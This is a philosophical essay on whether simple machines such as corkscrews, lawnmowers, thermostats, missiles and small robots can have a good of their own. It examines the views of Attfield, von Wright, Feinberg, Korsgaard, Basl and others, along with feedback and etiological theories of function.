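# Can simple machines have a good of their own, and would that give them moral status?

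## What it means to have a good of one's own

Moral philosophers ask which things matter for their own sake, rather than because somebody owns, needs or enjoys them. Human beings do, and most people would add at least some animals. Environmental ethicists have argued for half a century about whether to add trees, and machines came into the discussion through that argument. A tree has no feelings, as far as anyone knows, but water seems good for it and acid seems bad. Oil likewise seems good for a lawnmower and rust seems bad, so anyone who concludes that the tree has interests has to explain why the lawnmower has none. Frederik Kaufman made this objection in a 1994 paper in *Environmental Ethics*, and Robin Attfield defended trees against it a year later in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*.

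Oil stops the metal surfaces in a car engine from grinding against each other, and an engine that runs dry will seize. Almost anyone would say that oil is good for the engine, but that leaves three questions open. Is anything really good for the engine, or is this only a loose way of saying that oil keeps it running? If something is good for the engine, is that good the engine's own, or does it belong to the driver who wants to get to work? And if the good is the engine's own, does anyone have to take it into account when deciding what to do with the car? The common-sense view is probably that oil is good for the engine but that the good is not the engine's own. One could also hold that the engine has a good of its own but that no one needs to care about it, which is close to John Basl's position in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*.

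### Moral status and the machines in question

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. On the ordinary view, a vandal who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, distinguished duties *regarding* a thing from duties *to* it. People can have duties regarding rocks, buildings and lawns without owing them anything.

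A moral patient is a thing whose welfare or interests moral agents must take into account for its own sake. This definition is close to Basl's, but he uses "moral status" more broadly, for any reason a thing might matter in moral deliberation. In his usage, a machine could have some kind of moral status, or be valuable in itself, without being a moral patient.

Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 paper "On Being Morally Considerable" distinguishes whether a thing counts morally at all, which he calls *considerability*, from how much it counts, which he calls *significance*. Both terms are still in use. A person may hold that a mouse and a child are both considerable and that the child is far more significant. Neither judgment is enough to settle how to act. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) gives the example of eating meat. Someone who knew that animals deserve moral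 consideration still could not tell whether eating them is wrong without knowing whether they have rights, or how to weigh their interests against those of others. Similarly, a proof that lawnmowers are considerable would not show that it is wrong to scrap one.

Goodpaster also explained why a thing's good matters to ethics. As Attfield reports the argument, doing good and avoiding harm are central to ethics, so we need to know what can be benefited or harmed, and the natural candidates are things that have a good of their own. Goodpaster thought these included every living thing. His view is biocentrism, which holds that all living things have moral status, whether or not they are sentient (capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience). Albert Schweitzer was its best-known early advocate. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*, credits Paul Taylor, who wrote *Respect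 for Nature* (1986), with giving it a Kantian foundation. Kant demanded respect for rational beings as ends in themselves, later writers extended that respect to animals that experience their own lives, and Taylor extended it to plants and microbes.

The machines at issue are artifacts with working parts that are not reasonably sophisticated products of artificial intelligence. Can openers, lawnmowers and thermostats qualify, but a wall does not because it has no working parts. Basl's term "mere machine" instead covers any machine without the capacity for attitudes, however intelligent it is. He assumes that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious, so a very able computer program might still be a mere machine. Whatever intelligence requires, a can opener's good, if it has one, cannot come from thinking or feeling.

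### What people mean by "good for the engine"

In the chapter "Utilitarian and Medical Goodness" of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes things that are *beneficial* from things that are *merely useful*. A beneficial thing promotes the good, or welfare, of some being, while a merely useful thing helps toward some end that somebody has. His first examples of beneficial things are medicine for the sick, rain for the crops, and lubrication for the car. Knowing the local language is merely useful to a tourist, since nobody would say that it "does him good", as a holiday might.

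Von Wright then distinguishes the two kinds of judgment with the example of a man who is training to become a good runner and wonders whether to give up smoking. Whether smoking will spoil his running is a purely causal question, and the answer could be different for a man with another constitution. Whether smoking is bad *for him* is partly a causal question about what the smoke does to his body, but it also depends on whether those effects bear on his good. Von Wright calls this second part axiological (having to do with value) and says that it is more like a relation of belonging than a causal one.

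A thing has a good of its own if it can itself fare well or badly, and its faring well is not just its being useful to others. Nobody disputes that oil reduces friction in an engine, or that the engine seizes without it. The dispute is over whether running smoothly is good for the engine itself or only suits the people who use it, and measuring wear on the cylinder walls won't settle that.

Having a good of one's own is easily confused with other kinds of goodness. A good engine, in the sense of a good specimen, serves the purposes of engines well. Von Wright points out that even a poor knife can be useful, and that the better of two knives that both carve meat need not be a good carving knife. Excellence of a kind therefore differs from usefulness. It also differs from welfare, since a good bomb blows itself to pieces on cue, and it would be strange to conclude that the bomb fares well by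 being blown to pieces.

Having intrinsic value is also different from having a good of one's own. Langton (2007) sets out two distinctions that Christine Korsgaard had accused moral philosophers of conflating. The first is between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means. The second is between things that have value in themselves and things that get their value from elsewhere. Suppose a collector cherishes a vintage car for its own sake and never drives it. The car's value may well come from his devotion. Even if the car were valuable in itself, as some people think a canyon is, it would not follow that anything can go well or badly for the car or the canyon. Intrinsic value gives us a reason to preserve a thing, but we can act for the thing's sake only if something counts as doing it good.

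### What would make a good the thing's own

Von Wright includes lubrication in his list of benefits, but he reconsiders it a few pages later, when he asks which kinds of being have a good at all. A car's goodness, he observes, is its goodness for human purposes. Oil keeps the car fit for those purposes, so if it serves anyone's good, it serves that of the owner or user. Von Wright says only that this "may be argued". His own criterion is that a being has a good only if it can meaningfully be said to be well or ill, to thrive or flourish, to be happy or miserable, and he thinks that these descriptions go with having a life. On his view, plants and animals have lives in the primary sense, while a car has a life, and therefore a good, only metaphorically, as when a driver says that his car does not like the local roads.

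The argument has to rest mostly on the criterion of life, because the point about human purposes is not enough by itself. People also breed apple trees for their own purposes, and Attfield is surely right that a cultivated apple tree can flourish in much the way a crab apple does. Under von Wright's criterion, having a good and being alive go together, but the criterion does not explain what about being alive makes a good belong to the thing that has it.

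For Taylor, an organism has a good of its own because it is a "teleological centre of a life", a phrase Carter quotes as Taylor's test of what counts morally. "Teleological" means directed at ends. A tree's internal processes and its responses to its surroundings tend toward growth, survival and reproduction, and what helps or hinders those ends is good or bad for the tree. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require a mind, but it also comes close to including machines, since a thermostat is directed at an end too. Only the words "of a life" clearly exclude the thermostat, and a sceptic will ask why being alive should matter if being directed at ends already explains how things can be good or bad for a tree.

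Attfield holds that a living thing flourishes when it develops most of the inherited capacities characteristic of its kind, and that its health is a further good. He admits that lawnmowers have capacities, that refrigerators can hold themselves in a steady state, and that the possibility of damaging such things strongly suggests that they have a good. But he thinks this good, if there is one, depends entirely on their makers' design, whereas the good of a living creature derives from its own nature. He is therefore open to the idea that things can be good for a machine, but denies that the good is the machine's own. The strength of that denial depends on where a machine's ends come from and whether their origin matters.

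Feinberg ties having a good of one's own to having desires. A custodian who keeps the Taj Mahal in repair does so for the sake of national pride and art lovers, not for the building's own welfare, whereas a trustee who looks after money left to a dog acts for the dog's benefit. Feinberg explains the difference by saying that mere things have no *conative* life, meaning no wishes, urges or strivings from which interests could arise. His first statement of the idea also includes unconscious drives and goals, and even "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments", which would seem to give trees interests. When he discusses plants, he narrows it so that interests require desires, and desires require something like belief. A creature that came into existence "all 'wound up'" to pursue some outcome, without any grasp of what it was pursuing, would not have a desire in his sense,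 which excludes both clocks and trees.

That is consistent, but only because Feinberg claims that plants need things in order to perform their functions and that human interests assign those functions. This may be true of a hedge, but it is hard to believe of moss on an island that nobody has ever visited, whose tissues held water long before there were people to assign them that function. Someone who shares Feinberg's doubts about plants would do better to admit that the moss has functions of its own but deny that having functions amounts to having a good.

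Korsgaard's account leaves room for that reply. She holds in *On Having a Good* (2014) that "good-for" is prior to "good", so everything good is good for someone. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, adds that agents call things simply good when they see them as fit to be the ends of action. A thing's *functional good* is whatever enables it to function well. A *final good* is something worth pursuing as an end, and it has to be good for someone. A car has a functional good, since riding the brakes impairs its working and an oil change preserves it, but people gave the car its function, so its good derives from theirs. Korsgaard notes in *The Human Good* that organisms maintain their own forms and ordinarily do nothing else, so their function is to be what they are. A tree's functional good therefore does not depend on anyone else's purposes. But she thinks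 that what is good for a conscious animal must also have something to do with how its life goes from its own point of view, and neither trees nor engines have a point of view.

None of these philosophers gives an ordinary machine a good of its own, but their reasons differ so much that they would disagree about a less ordinary one. Suppose a machine did nothing but repair itself and replace its own worn parts. It would fail Feinberg's test, because it has no beliefs or desires. It would seem to meet the condition that Korsgaard uses to tell organisms from artifacts, at least for functional good. Von Wright would have to ask whether people spoke of its life literally.

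### Taking an interest and having an interest

Having an interest in something, in the sense that it is good for one, differs from taking an interest in it, which means caring about it and so requires a mind. A man who enjoys smoking forty cigarettes a day and has no wish to stop still has an interest in stopping, because it would be good for him whether or not he cares.

The distinction answers one objection to the whole subject, that trees and engines obviously do not want anything. Taylor relied on it in defending the moral claims of plants. Someone can say that a maple has an interest in clean rain without believing that the maple cares about the rain. Kaufman accepted that "interests" can be read in two ways, and Attfield quotes him on what follows from each. If interests are what a thing desires, or would desire under ideal conditions, moral concern extends only to things capable of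 desire, but if having interests means having a good or a well-being, many things without consciousness qualify.

The smoker's case shows that someone can have an interest in something without wanting it now, but not that something incapable of wanting, such as an engine, can have an interest. The smoker wants other things that quitting would help him get, such as enough breath to climb the stairs and enough years to see his children grow up. He might also want to quit if he understood the risks properly and thought about them calmly, which is why Kaufman's formula includes the words "or would desire".

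Attfield offers harder cases. A person's health can improve or decline during sleep, and even during a coma, when the person prefers nothing. He also discusses a creature Kaufman imagined, which believes and reasons but cares about nothing. Attfield thinks true beliefs would be better for this creature than false ones, so it would have interests it didn't care about. The sleep case doesn't settle the question, because sleepers wake up and have preferences about their health. Kaufman's creature avoids that problem, but it persuades only those who already think something can be good for a thing that doesn't care about it.

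Basl describes two men, Sam and Sham, whose lives are alike except that Sham's wife is secretly unfaithful in a way he will never discover. Sam plausibly has the better life, even if Sham could say truthfully that he would not care. If so, an authentic life is good for a person whatever his attitude to it. Basl adds, however, that it can be good only for a being able to understand what an authentic life is. A consciousness that could see colours and do nothing else would lose nothing by being deceived. On this view, a person's welfare can include more than what he wants, but it still depends on his having a certain sort of mind. An argument that starts from human welfare will therefore tend not to extend to simple machines such as can openers.

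Bodily health seemed the most promising way to explain how something without a mind could have a good, but von Wright's analysis of health still depends on pain and wants. He argues that an organ is bad because it harms the being it belongs to, by causing pain or frustrating wants. He then considers a man with a sub-normal organ who feels no discomfort and does not want to do anything it prevents. After some hesitation, von Wright decides that the organ is bad only because people normally have the wants this man lacks. This account cannot explain why blighted leaves are bad for a tree, since they cause no pain and frustrate no wants, not even normal ones, yet von Wright counts plants among the beings that have a good. Attfield avoids the difficulty by refusing to analyse health in terms of feeling or preference, but he then needs another account of why a failing leaf is bad for the tree while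 a failing bearing is not, in the same sense, bad for the mower.

### Tests from ordinary language

Philosophers on both sides appeal to the way people talk. For example, gardeners find weed killer useful because it is bad for weeds. This explanation would make no sense if "bad for weeds" only meant "bad for the people who have an interest in the weeds", because those people want the weeds dead. So it seems that the weeds must have a good of their own, which the weed killer damages.

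Feinberg addresses this difficulty in a footnote. He concedes that people speak of weeds as flourishing even when no human interest flourishes with them, but he attributes this to irony or to an animistic metaphor that likens the weeds to prospering businessmen. That seems too quick, since a label that describes weed killer as bad for weeds isn't being ironic. He could better reply that "bad for weeds" just means "kills weeds" or "stops weeds growing", which is a causal claim, and that the only value in the explanation is value to the gardener.

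The test would also give machines a good of their own, which defenders of plants would not want. Sand is bad for engines, which is why saboteurs use it, and damp is bad for old landmines, which everyone welcomes. "Bad for" can't mean bad for the speaker's purposes in either case, so if the weed killer example shows that weeds have a good, the damp example should show that landmines have one too. The landmine does differ from the weed in that somebody designed it to explode, and damp defeats that purpose even if nobody now shares it. But "bad for" is used of both, so it takes a theory about purposes, not just the phrase, to distinguish them.

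A second test is based on the words people use for injury and cure. Attfield observes that people speak of damaging machines rather than harming or injuring them, and of repairing or mending them rather than curing or healing them. He takes this to reflect the dependence of a machine's good on human purposes. Speakers do follow this pattern, but not consistently. They also say that frost damages fruit trees and that surgeons repair hearts. Von Wright, who agrees with Attfield about artifacts, finds it "not unnatural" to say that violent shocks will do harm to a watch. His own test has a similar problem, because it separates benefits from merely useful things by whether they can be said to "do good to" something, and by that test oil is a benefit, just as medicine and rain are. To avoid this result, von Wright had to use an argument that did not rest on usage.

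Talk of needs is also ambiguous. Feinberg notes that "A needs X" may mean either that X is necessary for A to reach a goal or perform a function, or that going without X would harm A. A car needs petrol and oil in the first sense, but he says an empty tank is no tragedy for it. A child needs a meal in both senses. He also warns against reading much into "good for", since people say that certain paints are good or bad for interior walls without supposing that walls have a welfare. This useful caution applies to his own view as well as his opponents'. If the way people talk about walls is no evidence that walls have a welfare, then the oddity of saying that an engine has "interests" is little evidence that it lacks them.

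Even the distinction between literal and metaphorical speech is an uncertain guide to what has a good. Arguments that plants have a good often rely on the word "flourish," for example. According to the dictionary Feinberg consulted, the word originally meant "to bear flowers" and applied literally only to plants; its use for people came later, by extension. If having a good depended on literally flourishing, roses would have a good and human beings would have one only in an extended sense. Neither Feinberg nor anyone else draws that conclusion, which suggests that people interpret the word according to what they already believe about who has a good.

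These tests show that speakers can, without confusion, think of a thing as going well or badly by a standard other than their own convenience. That is enough to answer a critic who says that "good for the weed" is gibberish. The tests cannot show where the standard comes from or whether it has any moral importance. Usage also varies with feeling, as von Wright noticed when he remarked that people talk of objects as thriving or miserable particularly when they are attached to them. He accepted that people speak of the good of families, nations and states, but he doubted that there was any way to decide whether such things have a life except by pointing to analogies in language. He also asked whether the good of a nation reduces to the good of its members, which cannot be settled by studying usage. We can likewise ask whether the good of an engine reduces to the good of the people who build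 and drive it.

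## The machines proposed as examples

A robot that stops at the edge of a table seems more likely to have a good of its own than a corkscrew does. Attfield takes Kaufman's argument to be about the ends of machines in general, not any special purposiveness of computers, so it did not depend on the choice of machine. Other writers argue from particular machines, which differ in how much they can do without a person's help.

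### Hand tools

Basl's simplest examples are hand tools. He argues in his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, that whatever gives plants moral status would also give it to artifacts, "everything from can openers to computers", in the words of the bookseller Hive's online blurb. Dunnington sets out the reasoning for corkscrews in a review with the same title as the book. A corkscrew has an end, because people selected its features for pulling corks, and things go well for it to the extent that this end is achieved. Basl accepts that the corkscrew therefore has a welfare but denies that this gives it moral status. He uses the example against biocentrists, who want to say that a weed's welfare matters morally and a corkscrew's does not.

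A can opener has more working parts than a simple corkscrew. One wheel cuts the lid, a toothed wheel grips the rim, and a crank turns them. On Basl's view, oil on the axle would be good for the can opener and rust on the cutting wheel would be bad for it. The example is strong because a can opener's purpose is clear. But a can opener does nothing until somebody picks it up, and nothing in it resists the rust. It also can't repair a chipped wheel the way a maple grows new tissue over the wound from a torn branch.

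Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, uses a chef's knife to argue against tools having a good of their own. The knife's features have functions. The blade curves so that it can rock back and forth on the board, and the edge is sharp enough for fine cuts. People also say that washing a knife by hand is good for it. Moosavi thinks they typically mean that it is good for the knife's functioning, not for the knife itself, and she is surely right about most cooks. Basl could agree with her about the cooks and reply that, for a knife, faring well is just functioning well. They disagree over whether faring well requires anything more, and the knife is a hard case for Basl because it is so difficult to picture the knife itself benefiting.

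### Powered machines

Attfield's example of an artifact with capacities is a lawnmower. Fresh petrol, clean oil and a sharp blade seem good for a mower, and stones in the grass seem bad for it. Once someone pulls the cord, the engine can keep running because the momentum from each power stroke carries the piston through the compression needed for the next. Unlike a can opener, the mower therefore has an activity that can falter or stop.

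Running also wears the mower out. Each stroke rubs a little metal off the cylinder, and the engine doesn't replace it, whereas a tree uses the sugar its leaves make to grow more leaves. A car is slightly more like a tree, because its engine drives an alternator that recharges the battery that started it. But a car can't refuel itself or replace a tyre, and it will soon stop running if its owner doesn't look after it.

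### Machines regulated by feedback

Some machines use feedback, which means they measure a condition, compare it with a set value and act to reduce the difference. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and the bending closes a switch that turns on the heating. A refrigerator turns on its cooling when its interior gets too warm. Attfield's refrigerator is harder for him to dismiss than his mower, because it maintains a steady state, as living bodies do.

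The comparison with living bodies is weaker than it looks, because a refrigerator regulates the temperature of its contents, while a human body that sweats in the heat regulates its own. The refrigerator's motor may be overheating while the milk inside stays at four degrees. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm but does nothing about the dust on its own contacts. Some refrigerators do have a switch that cuts the power when the compressor motor gets too hot. That switch is a better reason than the steady temperature inside to think that something could be good for the refrigerator.

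A heat-seeking missile is the most impressive of the simple feedback machines. It compares its heading with the direction of a hot engine and moves its fins to reduce the difference, so it turns when the aircraft turns. It can reach the same end by many routes and correct for disturbances, which is much of what people mean when they call an animal's behaviour purposive. By that standard, a missile is a far better candidate than a corkscrew for having a good of its own. A flare that drew it off course would be bad for it, if anything is. But the missile destroys itself when it reaches its target, which weakens the example.

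### Computers without attitudes

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl lists chess computers, missile guidance systems and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He treats all of them as mere machines because he sees no evidence that they are conscious. A program's announcement that it dislikes something isn't evidence of consciousness, since somebody programmed the announcement. Basl is also unmoved by the objection that there is no evidence *against* their being conscious, because the same would be true of toasters and corkscrews. He adds that even if computers did have attitudes, nobody could tell whether a computer enjoyed running its program or hated it.

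Basl also considers whether the software in a self-driving car might have concepts, in the thin sense that it reliably classifies things as stop signs. Perhaps a machine could have the concept of authenticity in the same sense. He doubts that such a machine would be worse off if it classified itself as a self-driving car when it was only a simulation of one. If he is right, cleverness adds very little to the good of a machine that lacks attitudes, and such a computer's good would have to be the same sort of thing as a toaster's.

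It is hard to say what a laptop's good would be. Basl writes that his own computer's parts have purposes and that the computer itself has "myriad ends". A laptop has some features that protect it from damage, such as a fan that speeds up as the processor heats, and coffee on the keyboard is bad for it in whatever sense rust is bad for an engine. But its owner may use it for accounts one day and games the next. If someone deletes the accounting program, the laptop can do fewer things but is in as good a condition as before.

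A chess computer's only obvious end is to win, but losing doesn't damage it or stop it from playing again. Basl gives a chess computer playing against itself as an example of conflicting teleo interests, the interests a thing has because its parts are organized toward ends. If winning were good for the computer, every decisive game against itself would be both good and bad for it. Treating the two sides as separate subjects would avoid this, but they may be the same program running on the same processor, so it seems more sensible to conclude that winning was never good for the computer.

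### Tortoises and a machine that copies itself

Two machines from the late 1940s behave more like living things. They come from work on brains and computation, not ethics, but they make good test cases because each has an ability that people associate with being alive.

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small three-wheeled robots in Bristol, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and a very simple circuit. A tortoise normally drove toward moderate light and turned away from very bright light. As its battery ran down, it stopped turning away from bright light, so the bright lamp in its hutch drew it onto the charging contacts. Once recharged, it drove out again.

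If the lamp in the hutch had burned out, that would have been bad for the tortoise in a way that warm milk is not bad for a refrigerator, because the tortoise regulated its own power supply. It also had no chore like cutting grass. Walter wanted to see how much lifelike behaviour a few components could produce, so the tortoise served his purposes mainly by keeping itself going. Its need for a hutch provided by people doesn't count much against it, since a tree doesn't provide its own sunlight either. It matters more that people also had to replace the tortoise's worn parts. Because it could find power but could not mend anything, it falls well short of the self-repairing machine that would trouble Korsgaard.

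The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine like itself. In his early version, the machine sits among spare parts and carries a coded description of itself on a tape. One unit builds whatever the tape describes, another copies the tape, and a third controls the order of these steps and puts the copied tape into the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape separately, the description doesn't have to cover the tape. If it did, it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann did not build this machine, and his more detailed later version is a pattern in an abstract grid of cells.

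The automaton's ability to reproduce does little to show that it has a good. Making a copy does not repair the original or make it last longer. A living thing can also do well or badly without being able to reproduce, since a sterile hybrid plant can thrive or wilt like any other. Walter's tortoise seems the better candidate, because at least some of what it does affects the tortoise itself.

### The robot at the edge of the table

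The NAO robot is a small humanoid that people can program to respond to spoken commands. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, describes an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, who wanted a robot that could disobey unclear, ambiguous or deliberately deceptive instructions. They gave a NAO a set of "felicity conditions", facts about the situation that determine whether it should carry out an order. One condition is whether obeying would violate a normative or ethical principle, which includes the possibility of "inadvertent or needless damage" to the robot.

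The researchers put the robot on a tabletop and told it to sit, which it did. When it was near the edge, they ordered it to walk off the table. It did not comply until a researcher coaxed it into his arms. The researchers were testing disobedience and made no claim about the robot's welfare.

Scheessele nevertheless concludes from the experiment that the robot, though not conscious, appears to have interests and a good of its own. He says it seems to have an end, "to remain intact". He draws on the etiological account, on which a part's function is what some process selected it for doing. Briggs and Scheutz selected the felicity conditions to let the robot disobey improper orders, so that is the conditions' function. The robot eventually walked off the table, which fits his reading, since a robot that somebody catches stays intact.

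This argument has a gap, however. Scheessele says the robot's function is to refuse improper orders, but the end he ascribes to it is staying intact, and the risk of damage is only one of the things that can make an order improper. If the researchers had selected felicity conditions that made a robot refuse only ambiguous orders, nobody would infer that it had the end of staying intact. Scheessele could repair the argument by relying on the damage condition alone and saying that the researchers selected that condition to keep the robot from harm.

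If Scheessele attributed an end of staying intact to the NAO robot because it was selected for avoiding damage, its ability to understand commands would hardly matter. Many robot vacuum cleaners have sensors that stop them at the top of the stairs, and many electric kettles have a switch that turns them off when they boil dry. Designers include both partly to prevent damage to the machine. Scheessele counts the NAO as an intelligent machine, but the feature that would support his conclusion is one it shares with a kettle. Either the kettle also has an end of staying intact, or something besides selection for avoiding damage must explain why the robot has one.

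### Lasting, working and doing the job

Oil helps a mower last, keeps it in working order and lets it cut grass. Since these usually go together, people can easily say that oil is good for the mower without deciding which of them constitutes the mower's good.

A match shows that lasting, staying fit for use and doing its job are different things. It has no working parts and so is not a machine, but the same distinction applies to machines. A match that spends fifty years in a dry drawer lasts and stays fit for use, but it never lights anything. If it gets soaked, it still lasts but is no longer fit for use. If someone strikes it to light a stove, it does its job and is gone within seconds.

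What is good for a missile also depends on what we take its good to be. If its good is doing its job, the best thing that can happen to it is to hit its target and explode, and a peace treaty that leaves it in storage is bad for it. If its good is lasting, the treaty is very good for it, and so is a museum that removes its warhead and fuel and preserves it. If its good is being in working order, it benefits when technicians test its batteries, and both the museum and the explosion are bad for it.

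Ordinary machines raise the same problem less dramatically. Sharpening a knife makes it cut better but also grinds some of it away. Basl says that we usually act in line with a machine's interests by using it as intended, but he concedes in a footnote that this may be true only if we also maintain it. A driver who brakes too hard and too often uses the brakes for their purpose but ruins them. I think the concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because even gentle braking wears down the pads.

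A missile's destruction when it succeeds does not by itself prove that it has no good, since Pacific salmon also die soon after they spawn. But we can tell a healthy salmon from a sick one without asking whether it will spawn. It is hard to find anything like health in a missile other than readiness to fire.

Moosavi gives a better reason for doubting that a machine's good consists in doing its job. She grants that somebody usually benefits when an end is achieved, but it need not be the thing that has the end. Eyes are for seeing, but it is the person who benefits when they see, not the eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, but the routine gains nothing when it works. In the same way, a missile strike may benefit the people who ordered it without benefiting the missile.

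Continued existence is no more promising on its own as an account of a machine's good. A rusted engine can last a century in a field, so anyone who thinks rust is bad for it must have more in mind than its survival. Working order fits what people say about oil and rust much better, and it avoids the conclusion that exploding is good for missiles. But whether something is in working order depends on its purpose. A starting pistol with a blocked barrel is in working order because it only has to make a noise, while an army pistol with the same blockage is broken. To tell whether a blocked pistol is defective, we need to know what it is for and what makes that its purpose.

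## Where a machine's ends could come from

A blocked barrel ruins an army pistol but not a starting pistol, because the gunmakers designed them for different purposes. An oak has no wishes and can't explain what its leaves are for, so if it has a good of its own, something else must determine what that good is. The same is true of an engine.

A theory of ends for mindless things has to avoid two faults, arbitrariness and projection. Biocentrists want to say that stepping on a plant harms it but breaking a rock in two doesn't harm the rock. Unless they can say what the plant has that the rock lacks, their view is arbitrary, and a critic could just as well claim that rocks have an interest in staying whole, or that oaks have an interest in rotting. As an example of projection, a forester who wants straight, knot-free timber plants oaks close together so that they shed their lower branches.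 If he says the crowded stand is doing well, he is talking about his own good rather than the oaks'. Moosavi reports that Basl accepts both requirements and adds that achieving the ends must be good *for the thing that has them*, not just good.

Most of the theories come from philosophers of biology, who wanted to explain how a heart can be *for* pumping blood if nobody designed it. McShane (2019) explains in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* that biocentrists adopted these theories in the 1980s and 1990s because theories of human welfare were increasingly based on pleasures, pains and preferences, which left plants with no welfare.

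A theory of this kind also has to separate a thing's function from its other effects, and to allow that a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but it isn't what the heart is for. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it.

### Feedback

In the 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow identified purposive behaviour with behaviour controlled by feedback, such as a thermostat's. They thought that a target-seeking torpedo was purposeful in itself, but that a gun was not, even though people use guns for purposes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed the idea. On this view, an end is roughly a state to which a system returns after a disturbance that is not too great.

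If someone opens a window and the room cools to 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 turns the heating on until the room is back at 20. When the sun warms the room, the heating stays off. Holding the room at 20 degrees is therefore the thermostat's end. An investigator who knew nothing about its makers could discover this by opening windows and watching, so the theory is neither arbitrary nor a projection.

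Feedback theories of goal-directedness include too much. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, but it would be odd to say the marble has an end. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, cite Mark Bedau's objection that feedback theories cannot separate goal-directed systems from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables that compensate for one another be able to vary independently. The marble's displacement fixes the force that returns it, while a room can be cold without a furnace coming on, unless somebody has installed a mechanism to connect the two. This seems a reasonable way to exclude the marble.

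Malfunction is harder to deal with. Suppose a thermostat's dial slips, so that it holds the room at 30 degrees when it reads 20. It returns the room to 30 after every disturbance, so by the definition its end is now 30 degrees and it is working perfectly, but anyone in the room would say it was broken. Similarly, when someone's blood pressure has been high for a long time, the reflex that steadies it begins to steady it around the higher level, but high blood pressure is not one of the body's ends.

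Christopher Boorse defined an organ's function as its contribution to the organism's goals of survival and reproduction. He tried to supply the missing standard with statistics, holding that an organ works normally if it contributes what such organs typically contribute. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, repeats Karen Neander's objection. If most people suddenly went blind, Boorse would have to say that eyes were no longer for seeing, when it is more natural to say that most eyes had stopped doing what they are for.

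The theory also leaves out things that obviously have a purpose, such as a can opener, which doesn't correct for anything or return to a particular state. Its purpose seems to depend on why somebody made it with that wheel and that crank.

### Selection by nature and by designers

Larry Wright made that thought into a theory in 1973. On his account, to say that the function of X is Z means two things:

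1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z results from X's being there.

Wright wanted one formula for functions in artifacts and organisms. A watch has a second hand because the hand makes seconds easier to read, and a person has a heart because hearts pump blood. Only the meaning of "because" differs, since a watchmaker had a reason to add the hand, while natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood.

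The formula counts too many effects as functions. In an example Moosavi borrows from Bedau, a stick floating down a river lodges against a rock and creates a backwash that holds the stick in place. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there, but creating backwash is not the stick's function. Most of Wright's successors therefore require that the "because" refer to a history of selection, and "the etiological account" usually means this version. This version also avoids seeming to rely on backward causation. A heart's pumping cannot explain how that heart came to exist, but the pumping of earlier hearts can, because it helped the animals that had them survive and leave offspring.

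The account fits the heart well. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make noise, because pumping helped ancestors leave more offspring and the noise did not. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, because damage does not change its ancestry. It malfunctions because it fails to do what hearts were selected for.

In the 1990s, Gary Varner built a theory of interests on biological functions, using two definitions that Holm sets out. A non-sentient organism has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing helps fulfil some biological function of the organism. An effect is an organ's biological function if and only if the organ has that effect and the organism has the organ because the effect was adaptive for its ancestors. Leaves have the function of photosynthesis and need sunlight to perform it, so a tree has an interest in sunlight, regardless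 of what anyone thinks of the tree. Varner intended the definitions to exclude machines, which are not products of natural selection. He wrote that we should abandon a theory based on biological needs if it implied that can openers and cars had interests.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler drew the conclusion that Varner wanted to avoid. They argued that if selection for an effect gives a part its end, it shouldn't matter whether the selection was natural or made by a designer. On this basis, Basl holds that a thing has a "teleo interest" in whatever promotes the ends that a selection process has given it. A tree's biological interests and a corkscrew's interests are then both teleo interests, differing only in the kind of selection involved.

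The corkscrew's maker chose a spiral because spirals grip cork, and a handle because handles give leverage, so the parts have those functions and the whole has the end of pulling corks. If the spiral's tip snaps off, the corkscrew malfunctions as a damaged heart does, because the break doesn't change why the spiral is there. Whatever keeps the tip sharp promotes the corkscrew's end and is therefore good for it. Someone may also use the corkscrew to wedge a window open, but it then functions *as* a wedge without wedging being its function. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, relies on this distinction but admits that nobody has worked out exactly how a designer's intentions and actions combine to give an artifact a function. Until somebody does, it will be unclear what function a sword has when its owner has hung it over the fireplace for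 a century.

McShane objects that selection history is the wrong kind of fact to determine what is good for anything. She imagines a plant whose ancestors lived in a warm, wet climate, where pores that released a lot of water kept them cool. The climate then turns cool and dry. The pores still have the function of releasing water quickly, but the plant may die if they keep doing so. She makes the same point about artifacts by imagining a car whose designer has fitted a button that blows it up. The button's purpose is to blow up the car, but being blown up is bad for the car if anything is.

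Basl replies to the case of the plant by saying that ends are nested. The pores' ends include releasing a lot of water, releasing an amount that suits the surroundings, and helping the plant survive. On this view, the pores serve one of the plant's ends while frustrating others. McShane answers that survival would then have to take priority whenever these ends conflict, and that an account of why the pores exist gives no reason to rank it first. She seems right, because anyone who ranks survival first is using an idea of what is good for the plant that did not come from its history.

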